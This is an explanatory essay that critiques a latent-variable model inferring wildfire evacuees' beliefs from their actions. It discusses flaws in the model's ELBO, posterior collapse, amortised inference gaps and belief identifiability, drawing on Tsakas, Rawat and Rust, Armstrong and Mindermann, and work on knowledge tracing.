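The model therefore infers beliefs from actions only across the training data as a whole. It learns from many residents' actions which circumstances tend to go with which beliefs, but it does not then use an individual's action to infer what she believed, as observers did with the hungry student and the food trucks. This may be exactly what an emergency planner needs, since the planner wants to know what people will believe before they act. A researcher who wants to know why one family stayed needs to infer that family's beliefs from its decision to stay.

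With six yes-or-no beliefs, that calculation is easy to add by applying Bayes' rule to the 64 combinations. Chen and colleagues say they need an inference network because dependencies over time and between beliefs make the exact posterior intractable. But for a single step with known earlier beliefs, computing it only requires a sum of 64 products.

### Where the training departs from the formula

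The derivation covers one step and treats the earlier beliefs $\mathbf{b}_{t-1}$ as known. Because they are actually unknown, Chen and colleagues substitute the model's own probabilities from the previous step. They then add up the bounds for the separate steps, but this sum is not guaranteed to be a lower bound for the whole sequence of actions.

Suppose a resident is equally likely to hold a belief or not and never changes her mind. At each of two steps, she prepares to leave with probability 0.8 if she holds the belief and 0.2 if she does not. The probability that she prepares at the first step and carries on as normal at the second is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and its logarithm is −1.833. Each action on its own has probability 0.5, so two perfect one-step bounds add up to −1.386, which is greater than the log probability they should bound from below.

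A bound for the whole sequence has to follow the beliefs from one step to the next. Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, write out the gap between such a bound and the true logarithm. Each step contributes a KL divergence, averaged over earlier latent variables drawn from the inference network, which takes the earlier actions as input. Chen and colleagues' sum is a valid bound for a slightly different model, one that treats the previous step's probabilities as fixed inputs. In that model, a woman who started packing after the official warning enters the next step with the same beliefs as a neighbour who ignored it, unless the next observation reflects what she did. An exact calculation would avoid this problem and takes little computation, since it has to consider only 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of successive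 combinations per step.

The second departure is in the action model. Chen and colleagues give it one probability for each belief, and it mixes the "holds it" and "does not hold it" embeddings according to that probability, whereas the bound averages over definite combinations of beliefs.

In the one-belief example, suppose that the probability of leaving rises linearly from 0.2 to 0.8 as the probability of the belief goes from 0 to 1. When the probability of the belief is 0.632, the probability of leaving is 0.579. Using the logarithm of 0.579 as the action term and subtracting the same KL term of 0.234 gives −0.780. This is higher than ln 0.38, which is −0.968, so it isn't a lower bound. The action term is now the logarithm of an average probability instead of an average of logarithms, and Jensen's inequality implies that this can only make it larger or leave it unchanged.

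The shortcut also discards information about which beliefs go together. In the earlier two-belief example, 10% of people with neither belief left, 30% with one and 90% with both. If each belief has a probability of 0.5 and people always hold both or neither, 50% leave. If they always hold exactly one, 30% leave. An action model that receives only the two probabilities of 0.5 must predict the same rate in both cases. The interactions in the wildfire model can therefore affect predicted actions only by changing the probabilities of individual beliefs.

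The trained model may still predict well despite the two departures. But its objective is only loosely a lower bound on the probability of what residents did, so the derivation alone does not justify the inferred beliefs.

### What happens without the ELBO

To see how much the ELBO contributed, Chen and colleagues trained a version of the model that kept the latent beliefs but maximised only the likelihood of the actions. They trained another that also left out the interactions between beliefs. The belief rows in the table show Spearman correlations with the survey ratings.

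| | Full model | No ELBO | No ELBO, no interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, intermediate actions | 0.844 | 0.479 | 0.480 |
| Accuracy, final decision | 0.916 | 0.783 | 0.781 |
| Home damaged or destroyed | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Neighbourhood damaged or destroyed | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Own injury | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Own death | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Others injured | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
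| Others die | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the ELBO is necessary because it makes beliefs explain observations and actions jointly. The fall in action accuracy is strange, though, because the ELBO is meant to stand in for the likelihood of the actions. A version that maximises this likelihood directly can reach any setting of the prior and the action model that the full version can, so it should fit the training actions at least as well if the optimisation succeeds. Its accuracy on intermediate actions is instead little more than half as high.

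The optimisation may have failed. At the start of training, the beliefs predicted from news barely help predict what a resident will do, so the action model can learn little from them. The inference network supplies beliefs that already reflect the action, and the action model can learn from those while the prior improves. If so, the ELBO helps the model find a good solution, and a different starting point or training schedule might do the same.

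Overfitting could also produce the drop. The version without the ELBO may have memorised its training residents and failed on new ones. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that limiting the flexibility of an inference network can keep the rest of a model from overfitting, so the network in the full version may have had this effect. Accuracy on the training data would help to separate the two explanations, since without the ELBO it would be low if the optimisation had failed and high if the model had overfitted. Chen and colleagues give only one accuracy figure per task for each version.

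If the true action leaked into the beliefs at test time, it would help only the full version. Chen and colleagues say they test with only the prior and the action model, which rules out such a leak if their code does the same.

The correlations with the survey fell much less than the accuracy on intermediate actions. Their average over the six beliefs went from 0.33 to 0.23, so about 70% of the agreement remained even though the model had learned little about how people act. Much of the remaining agreement probably comes from the language model, which supplies the starting score for each belief. Without any training on evacuations, a language model can predict that a resident who saw embers is likely to have rated the danger higher than one who only got a text message.

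We can't say exactly how much it contributes, because the version without the ELBO still learned something from actions. An untrained version that uses only the language model's starting scores would be a cleaner baseline. Even the average gain of 0.10 from the ELBO is hard to credit to residents' actions alone, because the inference network uses the language model's interpretation of those actions.

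### Beliefs that stop carrying information

Training with an ELBO can fail through *posterior collapse*, which the value of the bound does not reveal. The inference network gives the same answer, the prior, for every input, so the latent variables carry no information about the data. Researchers first studied this failure closely in variational autoencoders (VAEs), neural networks that summarise data such as images in a few latent variables and then reconstruct the data from the summary.

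The phone call example shows how this can happen with beliefs. All three models in the table give a resident who gets the call a 0.38 probability of leaving. The action and KL terms are for a resident who leaves, and the inference network is exact in each case.

| | Prior | P(leave) with belief | P(leave) without belief | Action term | KL term | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief influences leaving | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.734 | 0.234 | −0.968 |
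| Action model ignores belief | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.968 | 0 | −0.968 |
| Belief copies the action | 0.38 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.968 | −0.968 |

When the action model's predictions don't depend on the belief, we learn nothing from her leaving about whether she holds it. The posterior then equals the prior, but the bound is just as good as before.

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proved that collapse occurs, meaning the exact posterior equals the prior, if and only if the data are equally probable for every value of the latent variable. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data for each value, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If that probability is the same for every value, rescaling gives back the prior. If it differs anywhere, the posterior differs from the prior.

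They call such a latent variable non-identifiable, which is a narrower condition than the data failing to fix the variable's meaning uniquely. A belief variable can carry plenty of information about actions even when swapping its "yes" and "no" leaves the bound unchanged.

Better inference therefore does not prevent this kind of collapse. Wang and colleagues showed this with a simple linear model, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses no inference network. As they raised the noise in the data, the likelihood became flatter across values of the latent variable, and at the highest noise level the posterior collapsed even with this method.

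They also found that two models can fit the data almost equally well even when only one of them uses its latent variables. On a set of Yahoo texts, an ordinary VAE scored zero on all three of their measures of how much information its latent variables carried. A version they designed so that different latent values always gave different predictions scored well above zero on all three. The log-likelihoods were almost the same, at −519.7 for the ordinary VAE and −519.5 for the new version.

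In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later derived that collapse occurs when the noise the model assumes in its reconstructions exceeds the variance of the strongest pattern in the data. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) links collapse to a much older problem in factor analysis, where the same data are compatible with different scores on a hidden factor. It suggests the name "latent variable collapse" because the variable itself has lost its meaning.

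Wang and colleagues' theorem shows that the exact posterior cannot collapse if the latent space is identifiable. Clapham et al. (2026), in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, slightly overstate this when they summarise the theorem as ruling out collapse in an identifiable latent space whatever the architecture. Wang and colleagues point out that a restricted inference network can return the prior even when Bayes' rule would not, as in the first row of the earlier table, where the bound is −1.194. *Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* (2023) gives the general formula for the loss as $\ln p(a)$ minus the average of $\ln p(a \mid \mathbf{b})$ over the prior, which is 0.226 nats in the example.

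### Collapse when the model also sees the news

Unlike an ordinary VAE, the wildfire model has a prior that depends on the observation. News reaches the action model only through beliefs, so if the beliefs carried no information, the model's predictions could vary only with the resident's background, which the prompt about actions includes. An accuracy of 0.844 on intermediate actions makes such a complete collapse unlikely.

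A partial collapse is easier to miss. The beliefs may reflect what a resident saw and heard but gain nothing from her action. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, studied a related case in models that use latent variables to predict an output from an input. They proved that, in a linear version, more latent variables collapse when the input and output are more strongly correlated. If the input already determines the output, the latent variables can't add any information about it.

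Dang and colleagues then had a model predict the other three quarters of a handwritten digit from the bottom left one. The visible quarter left less variation unexplained for the digit 1 than for 9 or 7, and more latent variables collapsed. This result does not transfer directly to the wildfire model. Their models can pass the input straight to the output and have a fixed prior, whereas in the wildfire model the news can affect the predicted action only through the beliefs. But if the news predicts what people do, the wildfire model's prior can learn that relationship, and the action then adds little information.

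To detect collapse, Wang and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the inferred beliefs to the prior, the mutual information between the data and the latent variables, and the share of *active units*, which are latent variables whose inferred average has a variance above 0.01 across the data. In the wildfire model, though, a belief could easily count as active just because its probability is higher for people who saw flames. A better test is to take residents who had similar news and compare the inferred beliefs of those who left and those who stayed.

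It would also help to do this for separate groups, because an average over all residents would hide the differences between them. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) defines a local form of collapse, which concerns individual data points. Nearly everyone with flames at the fence may leave regardless of what they believe, so we can infer little about their beliefs from their leaving, but we may be able to infer a lot when a resident leaves after only a phone call.

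### Beliefs that copy the action

In the last row of the table of three models, the belief "my home is in danger" simply indicates that a resident left. The inference network sets the belief to "yes" when its input shows that the resident left, and the action model then predicts leaving from the "yes". Six yes-or-no variables are more than enough to encode the four intermediate actions in this way. The language model that feeds the network also receives a description of the action.

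This code is easy to detect if the news does not predict the action. The action term is then excellent during training, but the KL term is large and accuracy drops sharply when the prior has to supply the beliefs. If the news does predict the action, the prior can learn the code too. The KL term is then small and test accuracy stays high, even though all six belief variables only encode a forecast of the action.

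One sign of this would be that everyone who leaves has nearly the same six probabilities, whether a deputy told them to go or they saw their neighbour's roof on fire. A resident can leave quickly to protect her pets without expecting to die, and a useful belief model should be able to distinguish her from someone who leaves because he expects to die.

### An inference network that guesses badly

Even if the model's latent variables represent beliefs as intended, the inference network's guesses may differ from the results of Bayes' rule, because the network computes a guess for each resident in a single pass rather than searching for the best one. Statisticians call this approach amortised inference, because the computation used to train one network is spread over all the cases.

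*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) divides the resulting error into two parts. The *approximation gap* is the error that remains with the best guess of the permitted form. The *amortisation gap* is the error added when the network fails to find that guess. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) measured both on images. The two gaps were about equal for handwritten digits, but the amortisation gap was much larger for colour photographs. A larger inference network reduced the total error, mainly by shrinking the amortisation gap.

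The wildfire network has an approximation gap because it treats a resident's six beliefs as independent given her news and action. The gap may be small. In the earlier two-belief example, where holding both beliefs added a bonus of 1, an independent guess with the same two marginals is only 0.018 nats from the true distribution. Stronger interactions would make the gap larger.

The network also lacks information it needs, because its input includes the current observation and action but not the resident's earlier beliefs or her actions at other steps. Bayer and colleagues call the resulting error the *conditioning gap*, and a more flexible network can't remove it. Suppose two equally common kinds of resident get the same news and take the same action, but their earlier beliefs make the exact posterior 0.99 for one kind and 0.5 for the other. The network has to output the same probability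 for both. The average of the two posteriors is 0.745, but the output that maximises the ELBO is about 0.91, because the KL divergence heavily penalises putting probability where one of the exact posteriors has almost none.

This error can spread to the rest of the model, because training adjusts the prior and the action model to suit the network's guesses. Bayer and colleagues got better models when they gave the network the missing information in experiments on traffic flow, handwritten digits and aerial vehicles. They add that the gap is small when the current observation reveals the latent state, or when the state follows predictably from the previous one. A three-step fire survey in which people's fears shift may meet neither condition.

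### A KL term near zero

During training, the wildfire model's KL term started high, dropped sharply and settled around zero. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the inference network and the prior aligning and reaching a steady balance. The likelihood of the recorded actions rose at the same time, which they take to mean that the beliefs were becoming better predictors of what people do.

The inference network and the prior did come into alignment, but only the inference network receives the action as input. If the KL divergence between them is close to zero, learning whether a resident left or stayed barely changes the model's estimate of what she believed.

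A KL term that looks like zero may have an innocent explanation. We can learn about beliefs from an action only to the extent that we could not have predicted the action. If the model gives the two options in a decision probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08, and those probabilities are accurate, the average KL term under exact inference cannot exceed 0.28 nats. Even in the phone-call example, where the belief strongly affects leaving, the average over leavers and stayers is only 0.16 nats. Either value could look like zero on a graph that begins much higher, and Chen and colleagues do not give the final value.

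The term would also be near zero if the action model ignored the beliefs, but another of their experiments is evidence against this. They kept each observation fixed and reversed the beliefs the model was most sure of, setting probabilities below 0.2 to 1 and those above 0.8 to 0. This changed the predicted intermediate action in 65% of cases and the predicted final decision in 16%. The action model clearly uses its belief variables, at least for immediate reactions, but it would also use them if they encoded the action.

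The inference network may also have learned to ignore the action even though the exact posterior would change with it. To check, one could calculate the exact posterior for each resident twice, once as if she had left and once as if she had stayed, and compare both with the network's estimates. If the exact posteriors differ and the network's estimates do not, the network is wrongly ignoring the action. If the exact posteriors are also nearly the same, then within this model the woman on the hillside and the neighbour who drove away after the same call believed much the same things, and their actions cannot be used to tell their beliefs apart.

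## Why actions alone do not settle the beliefs

A model can fit every recorded action and still infer the wrong beliefs, because another model may fit the same actions equally well while inferring different beliefs. The first-person and third-person versions of the wildfire model were nearly such a pair, but they predicted different final decisions in many cases, so more data could have shown which was better. For some pairs of models, no number of recorded actions could show which is better.

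Two models are *observationally equivalent* if they give every possible observed action the same probability. A quantity in a model is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value uniquely, under the model's assumptions. If two observationally equivalent models assign different beliefs to a resident, her belief is not identifiable, and surveying more residents would not help.

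Model A in the table below is the earlier phone-call example with a second kind of news added. Model B is an invented rival.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the belief after a phone call | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Hold the belief after seeing embers | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Leave if they hold it | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Leave if they do not | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| **Predicted to leave after a phone call** | **0.38** | **0.38** |
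| **Predicted to leave after seeing embers** | **0.68** | **0.68** |

In Model B, seeing embers changes fewer minds, but beliefs have a stronger effect on what people do. The two models predict the same leaving rates but imply different beliefs for individuals. For a woman who left after a phone call, Bayes' rule gives a 63% probability that she thought her home was in danger under Model A and 86% under Model B. Adding other kinds of news would not help if each kind could have its own prior, because any two leaving probabilities, one above and one below all the observed rates, would still fit.

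### A belief and its opposite

The simplest ambiguity is in what the variable is named. The variable in Model A could instead stand for "my home is safe". After the call, the 70% of people who hold this belief leave with probability 0.2, and the other 30% leave with probability 0.8. The predicted share of leavers is still 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38.

Training could produce the second version while the modeller still calls the variable "my home is in danger". The modeller would then think that a woman who left had a 37% probability of believing her home was in danger, when the correct probability under the same model is 63%.

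If the six belief variables were exchangeable, meaning that nothing in the model tied any of them to a particular proposition, their names could be assigned in 6! = 720 orders. Each belief could also be reversed or left unchanged, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Together these make 720 × 64 = 46,080 relabellings, all with the same predictions.

Using a separate prompt for each belief rules out the reorderings in practice. To swap two names, the model would have to compute each belief's score from the other belief's prompt. This would be hard for the wildfire model to learn because all six beliefs share one small set of trained weights. A large network trained separately for each belief might learn it, since every prompt describes the same fire and the same resident.

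The prompts do not rule out any of the 64 ways to assign signs to the six beliefs. Chen and colleagues point out that actions cannot identify a belief's sign, because reversing the belief's meaning gives an equivalent likelihood. When they stopped tying each belief's starting score to the language model's "yes" and "no", all six beliefs correlated negatively with the survey, but accuracy on intermediate actions did not fall.

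Reversing beliefs also affects the interactions between them. Let $c_i = 1 - b_i$ stand for not holding belief $i$. If only belief $i$ is reversed, its interaction with belief $j$ becomes

$$\phi_{ij}\, b_i b_j = \phi_{ij}\, b_j - \phi_{ij}\, c_i b_j$$

so two beliefs that used to strengthen each other now weaken each other. If both are reversed, it becomes

$$\phi_{ij}\, b_i b_j = \phi_{ij} - \phi_{ij}\, c_i - \phi_{ij}\, c_j + \phi_{ij}\, c_i c_j$$

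If all the beliefs are reversed, the interaction keeps its sign, and the single-belief scores absorb the other terms. For example, if people who fear for their home also tend to fear injury, then people who are confident about their home also tend to be confident that they will stay unhurt. Checking which beliefs rise and fall together can therefore reveal that one of the six beliefs is reversed, but not that all six are.

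Relabelling is fairly easy to fix with one reliable fact about each belief, for instance that people who see embers are more likely to think their home is in danger than people who don't. It is harder to separate what a resident believes from what she stands to lose, because two accounts of her can differ even when both give the labels their correct meanings.

### A small chance of a large loss

Suppose a resident leaves when the probability that fire will reach her home, multiplied by what she would lose if she stayed and it did, exceeds the cost of leaving. One resident thinks the probability is 0.1 and the loss would be 1,000. Another thinks the probability is 0.5 and the loss would be 200. Both leave if leaving costs less than 100 and stay if it costs more. An observer who watched them at every possible cost would learn that the product is 100, but not the probability or the loss.

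Watching the same person respond to news seems to help. Suppose that after embers appear, the first resident would leave at any cost below 500. If her possible loss has not changed, her probability must have risen fivefold. No probability can exceed 1, so her loss must be at least 500, and her earlier probability was at most 0.2. The observer can now reject the account in which her earlier probability was 0.5.

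This conclusion depends on the cost of leaving being the same whether or not the fire comes. Economists call a person's utility *state-dependent* if the same outcome is worth different amounts to her in different states of the world. A night in a motel may seem a small price if her house burns and a ridiculous waste if it doesn't. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, writes the expected utility of an option $f$ as

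$$\sum_s \mu(s)\, u_s(f_s)$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the person's probability for state $s$, $f_s$ is what the option brings her in that state, and $u_s$ is how much she values it there. Now replace her belief $\mu$ with any other belief $\tilde\mu$ that gives every state some probability, and rescale her utilities:

$$\tilde u_s = \frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\, u_s$$

Multiplying $\tilde u_s$ by $\tilde\mu(s)$ gives back $\mu(s)\,u_s$, so every option has the same expected utility as before and she makes the same choices.

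Suppose leaving costs the first resident 60 and we change her probability of fire from 0.1 to 0.5. In the state where the fire comes, the formula multiplies her utilities by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so her loss from staying falls from 1,000 to 200 and the cost of leaving falls from 60 to 12. In the state where it doesn't come, the factor is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the cost of leaving rises to 108. The expected cost of leaving is still 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 108 = 60, and the expected loss from staying is still 100.

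With these new utilities, she leaves at any cost below 500 if the embers raise her probability to 0.9, just as she did with the old utilities when they raised it from 0.1 to 0.5. If she always chooses the better option, her actions are the same under both accounts, before and after the embers appear.

### The wife and the insurance company

Tsakas gives an example in which the error is very large. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological disease, has left a man completely paralysed. His wife privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. An insurance company offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it.

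An economist who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not her husband recovers will conclude that she thinks he has a 10% chance of staying paralyzed, since $10,000 is a tenth of the payout. But she loves him, and money means much more to her if he is well enough to enjoy it with her.

If she buys the policy at her maximum price, she is $90,000 better off if he remains paralysed and $10,000 worse off if he recovers. Let $\gamma_1$ be the value of a dollar to her if he recovers and $\gamma_2$ its value if he does not. She is indifferent between buying and not buying when

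$$0.9 \times 90{,}000 \times \gamma_2 = 0.1 \times 10{,}000 \times \gamma_1$$

which gives $\gamma_1 = 81\,\gamma_2$. Her choice fits a 10% chance of recovery if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers, and a 90% chance if it is worth the same either way.

Paying her for an accurate forecast would not solve the problem. Tsakas considers a quadratic scoring rule, which pays a person less the further her stated probability is from what happens. A dollar is worth more to her if her husband recovers, so she overstates his chances to earn more in that case. If she believed he had a 10% chance, she would report 90%.

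Tsakas adapted the example from letters between Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage, two major figures in rational choice theory. Savage's theory derived people's probabilities from their choices by assuming that utility does not depend on the state. He admitted to Aumann that "the problem is serious" but said he would live with it until someone found a better approach.

Some theorists have replied that this is not a real problem, because assuming state-independent utility is just a convenient way to divide a person's choices into tastes and probabilities. The probabilities may not be what she actually believes, but every division predicts the same choices, and the insurance company only needs to know that she will refuse to pay more than $10,000.

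Tsakas answers that people want to know beliefs for other purposes. Suppose the husband's employer will extend his contract only if he has more than an 80% chance of recovery, and uses his wife's belief as the best estimate. If the employer accepted the 90% figure, it would make a bad decision. An investor may also ask what a property expert thinks about house prices without caring whether the expert plans to buy a house.

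Both sides are right about the uses they have in mind. For a wildfire, the difference matters when officials can change what people believe. Suppose that leaving costs 150, so both of our residents stay. Officials then publish a forecast, which everyone trusts, that fire has a 50% chance of reaching the area. The resident who had thought the chance was 10% now expects to lose 500 by staying, and leaves. The other already thought it was 50%, so that resident still expects to lose 100 and stays. If the county instead reduces the cost of leaving to 50, both leave. A model that predicts their present choices perfectly could still lead the county to spend its money on warnings when people need trailers to make leaving easier.

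The wildfire model has no separate variable for what a resident stands to lose, which may make the problem harder to notice, but the problem remains. The action model learns how strongly people respond to each belief, so a strong response can make up for a weak belief, as in Models A and B at the beginning.

### The usual assumption about beliefs in economics

In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices. In the models they discuss, a person's behaviour depends on how much she values the future, what reward each action brings in each situation, and what she believes each action will lead to. They conclude that, in general, one can't recover all of these from behaviour. With three situations and two actions, their formula gives 22 unknowns, while the observed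 choices supply only three independent probabilities. The true number of unknowns is a little lower because probabilities must add up to 1, but it is still far more than three.

Economists usually solve the problem by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. They can then estimate those probabilities from records of what happened and treat the beliefs as known. For instance, if fire reached 10% of homes in the hillside resident's situation, an economist would assume that she thought the probability was 10%. If she would leave at any cost below 100, her possible loss must then be 1,000. (In models of choices over time, even knowing the beliefs does not fix the rewards.)

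But suppose she really thought the probability was 50% and that she would lose 200. If we assumed rational expectations, we would attribute her decision to an unusually strong attachment to her house instead of her mistaken belief. That is a strong assumption for a study of what people believe in a fire, because it allows residents to hold different beliefs if they have heard different things, but does not allow them to misjudge what they have heard.

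Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption and note that some methods depend on it implicitly. Methods that computer scientists call model-free learn directly from records of what followed each action, without estimating the probabilities as a separate step. Using them means assuming that the person expected what the records show. Rawat and Rust also mention evidence that people's beliefs can be distorted, including laboratory experiments in which subjects did not update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires.

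Fixing the reward instead of the beliefs sometimes works better. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust describe, Anderson and colleagues inferred what servers believed about how serve direction affects their chance of winning the game. They could reasonably set the reward to 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and they restricted the form the beliefs could take. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained why servers played less well than they could have.

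People don't make calculations like this during an evacuation. A researcher who assumed that everyone values their home at its market price would leave out the two horses, and would mistake any value they have to their owner for a belief about the fire.

### If people may decide in any way at all

The residents in these examples decide sensibly given what they believe and want. If the observer also has to learn how they decide, many more explanations fit their actions.

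Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person using two components. Her reward function $R$ scores each action in each situation. Her *planner* $p$ turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes all her good sense and biases. Mistaken beliefs also belong in the planner, since they affect how she acts on what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer already knows her *policy* $\pi$, which is what she would do in every situation, so watching her further would teach the observer nothing. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

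They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The short proof uses a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. The same argument applies to beliefs. If people may decide in any way, an observer can attribute any belief about the fire to the hillside resident and then choose a decision procedure that leads from that belief to staying at home.

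Armstrong and Mindermann give three absurd explanations that fit any policy, and a fourth that reverses whatever explanation one started with.

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for the hillside resident |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and stays because that is what she does |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Staying is all she wanted |
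| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates staying and always does what she hates most |
| A sensible planner, reversed | A sensible reward, reversed | She wants to lose the house and the horses but acts as if she wanted to keep them |

The fourth is a larger version of the relabelling problem, because the two reversals cancel each other out.

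The planner that ignores the reward resembles posterior collapse, and the reward that matches whatever she does resembles a belief that copies the action.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. On this measure, the absurd explanations are among the simplest, so preferring simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor, does not rule them out.

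Their argument starts from the fact that any compatible explanation contains enough information to work out her policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. An explanation therefore can't be much simpler than the policy. The first three in the table can be written as the policy plus a few lines of code, so they are close to this minimum. The fourth needs only two minus signs more than the explanation it reverses.

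A sensible explanation probably needs much more detail, because it has to include how strongly each bias affects the hillside resident in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for something. A full account would have to include how strong the effect is and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. For the resident, it would have to include how much she discounts text messages, how far her neighbours' calm reassures her, and how much worse her decisions are when she is tired.

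Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. The claim that the absurd explanations are almost as simple as possible follows if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, and no one has settled which languages count as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex, but they give only qualitative arguments for this.

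Yet people constantly infer one another's wishes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations, and that they did not learn these from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning ideas about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. An observer who assumes that people generally want to keep their animals alive and are at least somewhat competent at pursuing what they want can dismiss all four explanations in the table.

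Researchers can also restrict the planner. Many assume that people usually choose the best option but sometimes make random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann think this assumption is too strong because real mistakes are often systematic. They see promise, though, in a method that starts from it and then adapts to a person's biases. Another proposal is to treat apparent biases as the best use of limited mental effort. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

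Their first theorem poses little problem by itself, because anyone fitting a model of real people restricts the planner in some way. The result about simplicity matters more. It means that a researcher can't start with a very flexible model and rely on a general preference for simple solutions to find the sensible one. The model needs some information about what people are like.

The wildfire model gets much of this information from its language model, which probably rules out many absurd explanations. But the language model's assumptions come from the people who wrote its training text, and people's assumptions differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

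### When more data would help

Researchers sometimes say that a model is not identifiable when it has a different problem. A dispute over *Bayesian knowledge tracing* shows why the distinction matters. Tutoring programs use this model to estimate from a student's right and wrong answers whether she has learned a skill. Her knowledge is a yes-or-no latent variable, much like a belief in the wildfire model. Bayesian knowledge tracing uses four probabilities: that she knows the skill at the start, that she learns it between questions, that she guesses correctly without knowing it, and that she slips up despite knowing it.

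Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, argued that this model has no unique best fit. They compared three hypothetical parameter sets, including one in which students rarely guess and one with a guessing rate of 30%. All three predicted the same performance at each practice opportunity but gave different estimates of how many students knew the skill.

The following two models, with invented figures, work in the same way. Students do not forget what they have learned.

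| | Little guessing | More guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Know the skill at the start | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Learn it between questions | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Guess correctly without knowing | 0 | 0.30 |
| Slip up despite knowing | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Right on the first question** | **0.450** | **0.450** |
| **Right on the second question** | **0.495** | **0.495** |
| **Right on both** | **0.405** | **0.284** |

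The averages match because of how the model calculates them. If $k$ is the probability of knowing the skill at the start, $l$ of learning it, $g$ of guessing correctly and $s$ of slipping up, then the probability of a right answer to question $n$ is

$$(1-s) - (1-s-g)(1-k)(1-l)^{n-1}$$

The parameters $g$ and $k$ appear only in the product $(1-s-g)(1-k)$, which is 0.45 in both columns. A higher guessing rate can therefore exactly offset a lower starting level of knowledge on every question.

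They do not cancel out in the last row of the table. In the first model, a student who gets the first question right must know the skill and will probably get the second right too, whereas in the second model she may have been lucky. A researcher can tell the two models apart by following individual students instead of averaging the results for each question.

Gweon, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking student progress in a game-like learning*, described the model's identifiability problem as still poorly understood. A year later, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017), in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, argued that what Beck and Chang had found was not an identifiability problem. Knowledge tracing is a type of hidden Markov model, and they used an existing result about such models to show that it is identifiable under mild conditions. They treated "semantic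 model degeneracy" as a separate problem, in which the fitted parameters contradict their intended meaning. For instance, the parameters may imply that students who know a skill are more likely to get a question wrong than students who don't.

Beck and Chang's warning is still useful to anyone who looks only at average performance. But the correction changes what a researcher should do, because an identifiable model may only need more data. In a class of 20, one of the two models in the table predicts that about eight students will get both questions right and the other predicts about six, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 2,000 students, the predictions are about 810 and 567, and the researcher could tell which was right.

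More data does not help if the model is wrong. If fire has cut the only road, a model with no variable for the road would tend to classify trapped people as calm. It might have one best set of parameters, but data from a million more residents would only make the estimates of those parameters more precise. The researcher needs a better model in this case. When actions can't distinguish a belief from its opposite, or probability from loss, the model may be good, but the researcher needs information from a source other than actions.

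Fitting the model to simulated residents, whose beliefs the researcher has chosen, can help diagnose the problem. If different parameters fit equally well even with a very large simulated sample, the model is probably not identifiable. If fitting recovers the right parameters from a large sample but not from one the size of the survey, the data are too weak. If the model recovers the simulated beliefs but gives implausible estimates for real people, it may be misspecified.

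The wildfire surveys record up to three reactions and a final decision for each resident, so they contain some of the information that settled the knowledge-tracing example. But Chen and colleagues' training objective adds up a separate bound for each step, so it makes little use of whether the same people who prepared after the official warning also acted at once when they saw flames. Training on the probability of each resident's whole sequence of actions would use that information and could reduce the kind of ambiguity found between Models A and B.

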